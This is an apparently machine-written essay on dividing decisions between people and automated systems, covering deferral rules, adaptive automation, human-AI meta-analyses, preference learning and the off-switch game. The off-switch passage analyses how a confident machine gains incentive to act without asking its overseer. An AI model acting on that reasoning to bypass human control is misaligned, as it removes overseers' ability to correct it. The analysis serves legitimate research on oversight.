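| 1 in 20 | 14.5 | 30.7 | A |

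Designers seldom know the failure rate this well before a system goes into service. To be 95 percent confident that failures are rarer than 1 in 100, a company would need about 300 independent trials without a failure. If B lost 5,000 points per failure, the break-even rate would be about 1 in 1,200, and the company would need nearly 3,700 such trials. The trials would also have to resemble real operation, including the unusual traffic and faulty sensor readings that are most likely to cause failures.

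The size of the harm matters as much as its frequency. If B lost 150 points when it failed, it would still do worse than A in a failure, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but it would be the better choice unless failures were more common than about 1 in 14. A designer can't use the meta-analysis to find out which case she is in, because Kendall's tau measures only the order of the results, not their size.

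The two designs may also fail at different rates. If A fails once in 100 conflicts and B once in 200, the average loss is 10.9 points with A and 8.5 with B, so B is better even though each of its failures loses five times as many points as one of A's.

A designer can also try to reduce the harm each failure does. If regular practice at choosing turns by hand cut the loss from each of B's failures from 500 points to 200, B would be the better design as long as failures were rarer than about 1 in 26. The comparison would also have to include any loss from the practice itself.

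## Deciding case by case who decides

Designs A and B each handle every conflict the same way. But conflict software may be reliable in clear weather and poor around storms, and a controller who has time to think at noon may have none during the evening rush. A designer can instead write a rule that determines who decides each case when it arrives.

Some methods instead make this choice once per job. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, score a task on criteria such as complexity, uncertainty and stakes. They use the score to recommend full automation, AI advice for a person who decides, or a longer exchange between the two. They tried the method on three scientific jobs, including genome annotation. It takes little effort, but it treats easy and hard cases within a job the same way.

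### Misses and false alarms

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. It requires the probability that each will miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, the probability of a failure in the first place, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of giving the job to either one is:

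*p* × *m* × (cost of a miss) + (1 − *p*) × *f* × (cost of a false alarm)

Here *p* is the probability of a failure, *m* is the share of failures missed and *f* is the share of sound cases that set off an alarm. The designer picks whichever of the two has the lower cost.

Suppose a delivery drone's motor develops a fault on 1 flight in 1,000. Monitoring software misses 1 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of sound flights. An operator misses 10 percent of faults but raises a false alarm on only 0.1 percent of sound flights. The penalty is 1,000 points for a miss and 1 point for a false alarm, which brings the drone home unnecessarily. The software then averages 0.030 penalty points per flight and the operator 0.101, so the software should decide when to bring the drone home.

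If the parcels contain urgent medicines and the penalty for a false alarm is 10 points, the average penalty is 0.210 points for the software and 0.110 for the operator. The operator is now the better choice, although neither detects faults any better or worse than before. She is also the better choice under the original penalties if faults are ten times rarer, because false alarms then make up most of the software's average penalty.

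The Fitts list could not produce this reversal, because it compares abilities but leaves out how often they matter and the consequences of mistakes. But the calculation needs the kind of data that Price thought designers would never have. At 1 fault in 1,000 flights, a company would have to fly about 10,000 times to see ten faults, which is too few to tell a miss rate of 1 percent from one of 10 percent with much confidence.

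### An engine failure during take-off

The best choice can change within seconds as the probabilities change. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) describes his analysis of an engine-failure alert while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed, V1, and otherwise to take off and make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and begin to brake. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

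Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert if the pilot makes the decision and if the computer does. Well below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the situation. He concluded that designers should neither fully automate this decision nor always leave it to a person.

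These conclusions hold for his model and depend on its assumptions about how often pilots hesitate and how much harm a late decision does. They also conflict with the widely held principle that a person must always have the final authority. That principle is of little help here, because a pilot with one second to act can hardly take responsibility for having thought the decision through, whereas whoever wrote the rule can.

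An "Engine failure" message means the pilot should abort the takeoff below V1 and continue it above V1, so the pilot has to interpret the message before acting. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In a later experiment, he and two colleagues found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could shift between pilot and computer.

### Adaptive automation

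Adaptive automation shifts tasks between people and machines during operation, according to set criteria such as the operator's workload. The idea came out of a 1974 cockpit automation project that the US Air Force sponsored at the University of Illinois. According to Inagaki, the researchers found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting actions. They began to ask why a task should always belong to one of them if either could do it acceptably.

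Designers have three main ways to trigger a shift:

| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A critical event | The Aegis naval defence system has a mode that acts without an operator when there is too little time for one | The event says little about how busy this particular operator is |
| A measurement of the operator | Heart rate, pupil size or performance on a task | It may register a problem only after performance has dropped, and some people dislike being monitored |
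| A model of the operator | Software predicts an overload when two tasks compete for the same kind of attention | An accurate model is hard to build |

Tasks can shift from people to automation or back. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether handing a task back to people would make them better monitors. In three 30-minute sessions of simulated flight, participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system handled the engine task. For the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at detecting the automation's failures. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group did the engine task by hand for 10 minutes, while in another group only those whose monitoring had fallen short of a criterion did so. After the automation resumed the task, both groups detected significantly more of its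 failures.

In a 90-minute experiment, just ten minutes of manual work improved monitoring. But the group that switched to manual work at a fixed time benefited too, so Parasuraman and colleagues provide better evidence for returning the task to the operator than for choosing the moment to suit each person. An airline might get much of the benefit by returning tasks to pilots on a timetable, without sensors or a model of its pilots.

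*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) reports another experiment, in which the machine took over work when people were struggling. Participants supervised an unmanned aircraft and a ground vehicle on simulated reconnaissance missions while answering messages and watching a map for units that moved. One version of the system always identified targets for them, while an adaptive version did so only if they were missing too many changes on the map. Compared with manual work, both versions improved situation awareness and change detection and lowered workload. The adaptive version did significantly better than the constant one on workload and change detection. Because missed changes also triggered the automation, the improvement in detecting them is weaker evidence that whole missions would go better.

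Inagaki cites experiments with mixed results on who should decide when to switch. Two found advantages in leaving the choice to the operator. Two others suggest that the computer may choose better when workload changes abruptly, and that tired people are less likely to turn on automation that would help them. Rouse, an early researcher on the subject, argued that someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it.

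Frequent switching causes its own problems. In an experiment where a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, excessively short cycles disrupted performance. Each transfer of control also gives people another chance to lose track of what the machine is set to do. Before an Airbus crashed at Nagoya in 1994, its pilot had unintentionally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing. When he then tried to descend by hand, the autopilot increasingly counteracted his inputs.

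Researchers have more recently tried to find these problems at the design stage. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) start with a computer simulation of a driver's perception and decisions. An algorithm queries the simulation repeatedly to build a simpler model with a limited number of states. A second program treats driving as a game between the automation and this modelled driver, and searches for a strategy that avoids every unsafe state whatever the driver does. If no such strategy exists, the designers can refine the model or give the automation more powers, such as emergency braking when a driver ignores an alert.

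The result is a guarantee, which an average from a simulator study can't provide, but it covers only behaviour that the simplified driver model can produce. Hajnorouzi and colleagues therefore propose testing each strategy against the full simulation, which still only approximates a real driver, and feeding any failures back into the model. They had not yet applied this loop in their case study.

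### When to hand over a case

Adaptive automation usually reassigns a task for a period. Deferral reassigns a single case. The machine should hand a case to a person when

machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of asking

Asking a person to decide takes up her time, delays the decision and draws her attention away from other work. An AI agent's request for approval does the same, even if its user needs only a second to answer.

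In the example of the delivery drone above the park, the software puts the probability that a landing site is clear at 80 percent. Landing on an occupied site counts as a loss of 100 points, so the expected loss from landing is 20. The operator would decide wrongly 5 percent of the time, for an expected loss of 5 if her mistakes are equally bad, and asking her uses battery power worth 10. The total for asking is 15, which is less than 20, so the drone should ask. If the software were 90 percent sure, the expected loss from landing would be 10 and the drone should land.

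Many systems use a simpler rule and ask the operator whenever the machine's confidence falls below a threshold. This works if the operator is about equally accurate in every case. In fog, however, the operator's picture is as poor as the software's. If she would be wrong 18 percent of the time, asking her would lose 28 points in all, so the drone should not ask even though its software is only 80 percent sure.

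Both rules depend on the machine's confidence being accurate, so that about 80 of every 100 sites it rates at 80 percent are clear. Software can be confident and wrong, especially in cases unlike those its programmers used to train or test it. If people clear a space and the drone still registers a crowd with 99 percent confidence, the rule does not make it call the operator. Deferral is therefore better at catching difficulties that designers have seen before than unforeseen ones, which are a large part of the reason for keeping a person involved.

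### Learning to defer

Learning-to-defer algorithms train a model together with the rule for when it hands a case to a person. The rule could instead be added after training the model to decide every case as well as it can, but the best model to work alone may not be the best one to work beside a person.

Suppose a simple model has to classify 500 photographs taken by day and 500 taken at night, and training can give it one of two settings:

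| | Errors by day | Errors at night | Model alone | Operator takes the night photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 45 |
| Setting 2 | 5 | 100 | 105 | 25 |

The operator makes 20 errors on the night photographs. A company that trained the model first and then added the operator would choose setting 1 and end up with 45 errors. If it trained the model and the handover rule together, it would choose setting 2 and end up with only 25, because the operator would handle all the night photographs, on which setting 2 does very badly.

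Training looks for a predictor and a handover rule that minimise the average loss over all training cases, counting the machine's loss on the cases it keeps and the person's loss plus the cost of asking on the cases it hands over. This is difficult in practice because handing over is all or nothing, while the usual training methods improve a model by small steps. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, 2020) solves this by adding "ask the person" to the model's list of possible answers. For each case, training raises the score of the correct answer, and also the score of "ask" if the person got that case right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, "ask" scores highest where the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. This is the deferral rule with a cost of asking of zero, and the method can also handle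 other costs.

Each training case has to include the information available at the time, the correct answer and the decision of a person who had not seen the machine's answer. Many organisations have the information but few records of such decisions. The correct answer can be missing too, as when a bank refuses a loan and never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Rare, difficult cases need the most data. If an operator errs on 12 of 100 such cases, her true error rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 20 percent, and a new operator's rate may be different.

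The training data also come from people who worked before the rule was introduced. Once it is in use, the operator sees only the cases the machine hands over, and her error rate may differ from the one in the training data.

### A thousand cases

In an invented example, 900 of every 1,000 cases are routine and 100 are hard. The machine errs on 2 percent of the routine cases and 30 percent of the hard ones.

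| Arrangement | Routine errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine decides everything | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| A person takes the hard cases and errs on 12% | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| The machine recognises only half of the hard cases and hands those over | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| A person out of practice takes the hard cases and errs on 35% | 18 | 35 | 53 |
| The person also takes 100 routine cases, errs on 5% of those and stays in practice | 21 | 12 | 33 |

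The machine would err on 30 percent of the hard cases, and a person who is in practice errs on 12 percent. Asking her about 100 of them therefore prevents 18 errors, or 0.18 per question, so asking is worthwhile as long as the burden of each question is less than the harm from 0.18 of an error. If she loses practice and errs on 35 percent, asking her adds errors. A rule trained while she erred on 12 percent would go on asking. To notice the change, the company would have to keep checking her decisions against the correct answers.

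Nobody has shown that skill declines this much when people see only hard cases. People who see only hard cases might get better at them if they learn how each one turned out. But the last row shows why a company might give people some cases that the machine handles better. In this example, doing so adds 3 errors and prevents 23. A deferral rule applied to each case separately would never do this, because each routine case, taken alone, seems better left to the machine.

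### What experiments with people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. The pooled measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

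People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). An employer interested only in the outcomes these experiments measured would on average have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

Results varied widely around the average. The combination beat both the person and the AI when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In tasks that involved choosing from a set of options, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In creating text, images or other open-ended content, they had a small gain that was not significant by itself (*g* = 0.19), but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Showing people explanations or the AI's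 confidence made no significant difference.

One of the experiments shows how this can happen. It used the same procedure and an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling software that can. This explanation came after the fact, but it fits both rows, and it gives reason to doubt that a person will catch the errors of a machine that is much better at the task than she is.

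Part of the average loss may come from comparing the combination with whichever scored higher, the person or the machine. Even if the two are equally good, one will score higher in any given experiment by luck, which raises the score the combination has to beat.

The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about deferral. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain (*g* = 0.22) could easily be due to chance. The losses are therefore evidence against having a weaker decision-maker review every case, but not against sending her the cases she handles better.

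Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them different from those in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments, so it doesn't show that combinations of people and AI have become worse since 2024.

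Combinations of people and AI performed better, relative both to people alone and to the better of the two, when they divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This is encouraging for anyone designing a handover rule, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis for new experiments. Explanations, which had made no significant difference in 2024, were now associated with larger improvements over people alone.

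AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each step, and a model from another company agreed with 90 percent of sampled decisions from the first screening and 83 percent from the full reading. These are modest checks for an analysis of this size, but the main result matches that of the earlier analysis.

In the newer experiments, AI alone did significantly better than people alone at choosing between options. If models keep improving, people will outperform AI on fewer tasks, which is the condition under which the 2024 analysis found gains. An employer may still need a person for legal or ethical reasons, and then the relevant comparison is with people alone.

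### The off-switch game

In the deferral rule, a machine asks a person because she may know the right answer. Another reason to ask is that she may know better than the machine what she wants. "The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models this second case mathematically. A machine has a plan, and only the person knows the plan's value to her, *U*. The machine's objective is to maximise *U*. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and let her decide.

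If she always decides correctly, she allows the plan when *U* is positive and switches the machine off when *U* is negative. Letting her decide is then worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero. This is at least as good as acting without asking, which is worth the average of *U*, and at least as good as switching off, which is worth zero. It is better than both if the plan might be good and might be bad. A machine with this objective therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even without an instruction to do so.

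The result weakens when the person makes mistakes. Suppose that a plan is worth either +10 or −10, and that a person who errs 20 percent of the time blocks good plans and allows bad ones equally often:

| Probability that the plan is good | Act without asking | Ask a person who never errs | Ask a person who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

Asking is still the best option when the machine has a 60 percent chance of being right, but at 95 percent it would do better to ignore her. Under the deferral rule, with equal gains and losses and no penalty for asking, the machine should ask only if her error rate is below its own probability of being wrong, which is 40 percent in the first row and 5 percent in the second.

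A machine has an incentive to accept human control only while it is uncertain enough about what the person wants. As it learns her preferences from her choices, it becomes more certain and has less reason to ask her. This is harmless if it has learned them correctly. But if its designers left her real preferences out of the possibilities it considers, it may become 95 percent confident in a plan that warrants only 60 percent confidence, and act without asking when letting her decide would have been worth twice as much.

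## Building human judgement into the machine beforehand

When a machine has learned a person's preferences well enough to stop asking her, as in the off-switch game, it acts on judgement that people built into it earlier. Its behaviour then depends on what its designers managed to copy.

Suppose a drone company wants to copy its best operator, who has chosen landing sites for ten years. It could build software that picks the sites she would have picked, or it could try to copy her reasoning. She avoids a school field at three o'clock because children are leaving, so she would use it in August. If all the recorded flights took place in term time, software could match all her decisions and still avoid the empty field in summer.

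The operator also has authority, which includes the right to abandon a delivery and the duty to explain an accident. The records of her flights don't contain that authority. The company gave it to her, and if software replaces her, the company has to decide who gets it next.

### A formula that beats its expert

The simplest way to copy an expert's decisions is to fit a formula to them. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, did this with 29 clinical psychologists who had rated the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed each patient as psychotic or neurotic, but the psychologists saw only the profiles.

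For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula, the weighted sum of 11 test scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. The ratings of a typical psychologist had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and those of a typical formula 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. Even when Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons.

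A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on different days. The formula keeps her usual weights and drops these fluctuations. Goldberg used an equation from earlier research to separate the effects:

psychologist's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

formula's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ

Here *R*ₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses, and *R*ₛ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the psychologist's judgements. *G* is the agreement between those two weighted sums. *C* measures any insight the psychologist has that a weighted sum leaves out, such as noticing that two scores mean more together than apart.

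On average, *G* was 0.68 and *R*ₑ was 0.46, which multiply to give the formula's 0.31. The psychologist's inconsistency (an *R*ₛ of 0.77) reduces this to about 0.24, and her extra insight adds back only about 0.05, less than the formula gains by being consistent.

The averaged ratings of all 29 psychologists support this explanation. These ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and the predictions of a formula fitted to them had a correlation of only 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled much of the individual fluctuation, so the formula had little left to remove.

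The gain from copying a single psychologist was small, and a formula also copies mistakes that experts share, such as giving too much weight to one score. A simple formula based on research into the diagnoses themselves reached 0.44. Goldberg therefore proposed modelling the expert only where outcomes are unavailable or unreliable. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who only occasionally learns whether he was right about a caller.

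Dudycha and Naylor, whom Goldberg quotes, concluded that the human "should be removed from the system and replaced by his own strategy". That is reasonable advice about decisions, but a weighted sum of 11 scores need not resemble the psychologist's reasoning, and Goldberg thought it probably inappropriate to use such models to explain how clinicians think. He also compared accuracy with the cost of an expert's time, but did not discuss who would be responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

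Someone also has to choose what goes into a formula. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) discusses how the Denver police chose a bullet with a formula that gave each criterion equal weight. Someone in Denver had to choose and defend that weighting, because tests of how badly a bullet injures people can't determine how much injuries should count against stopping power.

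### Expert systems

Expert systems were an attempt to copy the reasoning as well. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It had several hundred rules. Under one of them, round bacteria that grew in chains and reacted in a certain way to a stain counted as fairly strong evidence of streptococcus.

To get such rules, an engineer interviewed specialists about their decisions on real cases. The engineer wrote their explanations as if–then rules and ran the program on more cases. When a specialist disagreed with the result, they looked for the rule responsible and corrected it or added another.

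This could work very well in a narrow field. In a blind test published in 1979, eight specialists assessed treatments for ten patients with meningitis. They rated 65 percent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. MYCIN could also list the rules behind a recommendation, which Goldberg's formulas could not do in any medically meaningful way. But hospitals did not adopt it for routine care, and one unsettled question was who would be liable for its mistakes.

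The interviews became the main obstacle to building larger systems. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of the field, called acquiring knowledge the field's bottleneck. Experts often can't say how they recognise something, and may offer a textbook rule they don't follow themselves. They also leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. The drone operator might say that she never lands in a crowd, but not think to add that a crowd is no longer in the way once it has moved aside.

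Each case an expert system omits needs another rule, and each new rule can conflict with the old ones. As the rules accumulate, the effects of a change become harder to predict. The system records the reasons its experts could state, which makes it easy to inspect, but it may leave out much of their judgement.

### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

With machine learning, a program can learn from demonstrations instead of interviews. It can imitate what a person did in each situation. It can also use inverse reinforcement learning to work backwards from her actions to a reward function, a score for how good each outcome is to her, and then look for actions that score highly.

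In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Google researchers used data from 110 million trips to infer a reward function representing travellers' route preferences, including how they weighed traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these preferences improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. A program with a reward function can also predict who would want to cross a newly opened bridge, whereas a program that only imitates past trips has no example of anyone crossing it.

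For many tasks, such as answering a question politely, it is easier to compare two attempts than to demonstrate a perfect one. Companies that train chatbots therefore show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A common way to turn the choices into rewards is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the answers have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

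Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 70 of 100 raters choose the first answer, the best fit is a probability of 0.7, so:

*r*₁ − *r*₂ = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

A second stage of training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with higher rewards.

Suppose a user asks why a colleague is off work. One answer repeats a rumour about her illness, and the other declines to. Seventy of 100 raters prefer the first. The other 30 may have agreed but pressed the wrong button in a hurry, or they may have objected on principle to spreading a colleague's medical information. Either way, the gap between the two answers' scores is 0.85, and training favours the rumour. The gap would be the same if 7,000 of 10,000 raters preferred the first answer.

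The research that Rawat and Rust survey interprets the same formula in two ways. Economists usually assume that people choose what is best for them, and that their choices look random because observers can't see all their reasons. Machine-learning researchers often treat the randomness as part of how people act. The economists' interpretation allows that the 30 objectors may have had good reasons that observers can't see, but the fitted number is the same under both.

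A company could tell the two groups apart by recording who made each choice. Careless errors would be scattered over many topics, while principled objections would recur whenever an answer revealed private information. But a single reward for each answer doesn't preserve this distinction. Preference training copies the overall pattern of decisions without the raters' reasons. The raters don't have authority over the result either, because the company chose them, wrote their instructions and decided that 70 votes should outweigh 30.

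### Written principles

A company can also write down how it wants a model to behave. Anthropic researchers introduced one method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). They gave a language model requests designed to draw out harmful answers. They asked the model to criticise each answer in light of a written principle and then rewrite it. They then trained the model on the rewritten answers.

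In the next stage, the model produced pairs of answers, and a model judged which answer in each pair better fitted a principle. These judgements replaced human comparisons about harm, but people still compared answers for helpfulness. The researchers fitted a reward function to all the comparisons and trained the model to give answers that earned higher rewards.

A written principle can protect the 30 objectors. If it forbids revealing people's medical information, a model applying it should prefer a refusal, regardless of what most raters like. Outsiders can also read the principles and ask the company to defend them. This is the clearest way so far of showing who exercised authority over the design, without requiring anyone to interpret millions of rewards.

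Training changes the model's tendencies, but the model does not look up its principles the way MYCIN looked up its rules, so someone still has to test whether those tendencies match the text. The model's written criticisms do not prove how it reasoned, since it can produce a sensible explanation that had little to do with its answer. Principles also conflict. A request for a missing person's medical history sets privacy against safety, and a document that mentions both may not settle which takes priority.

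In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It mostly explains the company's values and asks the model to weigh them, with a small number of absolute prohibitions where a mistake would be especially serious. Anthropic chose to give the model more discretion, rather than a longer list of rules, partly because rules can't anticipate every situation.

### What people want and how badly they pursue it

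A deeper problem than careless raters is that a person's choices may reflect either what she wants or a mistake about how to get it. Suppose the drone operator keeps landing in a distant field instead of a nearby car park. She may care a great deal about the people in the car park, or she may want the quickest landing and be bad at judging distances. A program that copies her decisions will choose the field in either case, but one that tries to give her what she wants should use the car park if she is misjudging the distance.

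Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including all her biases. They assume that a machine already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn by watching. Even then, any set of wants fits her behaviour if it comes with a suitable planner. These three explanations all fit perfectly:

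| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | She does what she does regardless of what she wants |
| To do exactly what she does | She always takes the best action |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | She always takes the worst action |

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help here, because all three explanations are short once the behaviour is known. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the same behaviour. The same flights fit an operator who wants to protect crowds and is fairly good at it, and one who wants to endanger crowds and is just as bad at it. Reversing both the wants and the planner makes the explanation barely longer.

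Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, but their argument for this is less convincing. They point out that a reasonable explanation contains information about biases that is not in the behaviour itself. But laws of physics also contain information that a list of past events does not, and they may still be the shortest way to generate the list. The mirror image alone is enough to show that designers have to assume something about how people pursue their goals.

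Armstrong and Mindermann thought the problem might be solvable. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions. The researchers hoped that a few minimal assumptions would let a machine infer the rest.

Some researchers had tried this earlier. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that assumed people might have false beliefs or give too much weight to immediate rewards. In a simple grid world, the program inferred these faults along with the preferences. The researchers compared its conclusions with those of people who saw the same actions.

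A person's mistakes can even help a machine learn her preferences. If a driver always takes the better of two roads, her choices show which one she prefers but not by how much. If she makes more mistakes when the roads are nearly equal, the frequency of her mistakes shows how close the roads are in value to her. *Human irrationality* (2021) proves that some irrational behaviour reveals more about preferences than perfectly rational behaviour does, provided the machine has the right model of the irrationality.

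No model of a person will be exactly right, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that even a small error in the model can make a machine badly wrong about what the person wants. They showed this by constructing a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs only slightly from the model. The construction is artificial, because the differences occur at precisely the actions the machine happens to observe.

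Under a further assumption, they proved a reassuring limit:

average squared error in the inferred rewards ≤ (2 / *c*) × error in the model of the person

Halving the error in the model then halves the limit. The constant *c* is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on what the person wants. The assumption is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less inclined to choose it. If she prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding won't switch her to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails, but in their simulations and in a test with real players of a landing game, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the rewards.

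This answers well the worry that the machine would need a perfect model of human psychology, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume from the start that one set of rewards fits best. They also measure the model's error at the person's true rewards, which the machine is trying to learn. A designer can sensibly rule out an operator who secretly wants to endanger crowds by assuming that people are roughly competent, but that assumption comes from the designer rather than from the flights.

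More data don't remove the need for human judgement. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examines whether even infinitely many comparisons would reveal rewards that lead to the right behaviour, which depends on how people form their preferences. Several reward functions can also explain the same behaviour, a problem that Rawat and Rust still listed in 2026 among the basic difficulties of both economics and machine learning.

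### Centaur and the prediction of choices

A program can predict people's choices without separating what they want from the mistakes they make. The most ambitious attempt at such prediction so far is Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They collected 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote each experiment as text. The experiments ranged from slot-machine games and memory tests to moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich, the research centre where the project was based.

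They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, further on the responses of 90 percent of the participants in each experiment. This added 0.15 percent more parameters and took about five days on one processor. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the remaining participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments that allowed a comparison.

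Binz and colleagues report scores on a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentages, they give the typical probability that each model assigned to the choice a person actually made:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A slot-machine game with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
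| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks have different numbers of options. The extra training helped on every task, including logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. The other two changes were milder. One replaced spaceships with magic carpets, and the other used a slot-machine game with three options, when Centaur's training data already included such games with two options and with more than three.

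Whalen reported in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that the participants were also mostly educated people from industrialised Western countries. Binz planned to quadruple the data and broaden the population, and told Whalen that other researchers still needed to validate the model.

Critics have mostly objected to calling Centaur a model of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching outputs can't show whether Centaur thinks, because a system that thinks and one that doesn't can produce the same outputs. It also objects that Centaur's supporters assume similar behaviour is evidence of a similar mind.

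Many uses of Centaur don't require knowing how it makes its predictions. A company can use it to predict how customers will respond to a form, for example. Knowing how it works matters more if the company wants Centaur to make decisions, because the company then needs to know what the model will do where there are no human choices to compare.

Predicting choices is also different from making good ones. Centaur scores well when it reproduces people's mistakes, just as a perfect copy of a tired radiologist would miss the same tumours as she does. It reproduced both the average and the spread of strategies in a population, whereas Goldberg's formulas were useful because they removed some of the variation in human judgement.

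People also need judgement for questions that data can't settle. Centaur can estimate how many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but that estimate doesn't establish whether anyone should. If a hospital used such a model to decide who gets a ventilator, someone there would still have to justify the decision.

### Cases nobody foresaw

Fitts and colleagues suggested that judgement is whatever designers have failed to reduce to preset procedures. That definition alone rules out building judgement in beforehand, because anything designers manage to specify no longer counts as judgement.

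A better argument is that exceptions have exceptions. The drone must not land in a crowd unless people have cleared a space, and even then it must not land if they cleared the space because something there is on fire. Someone has to recognise which exception applies, and a rule for recognising it will need exceptions of its own. This explains much of the trouble expert systems had. The argument is weaker against learned systems, which don't need a designer to list the cases. A current model that can interpret images might well recognise both the cleared space and the fire, even without training on that combination.

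Some evidence indicates that what systems learn carries over to new cases. Centaur's training on other kinds of experiment improved its predictions about logical reasoning. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI alone also beat people alone at choosing between options. But experimenters designed those tasks and usually knew the right answers, so the results are weak evidence about the situations for which a company would keep a person on call.

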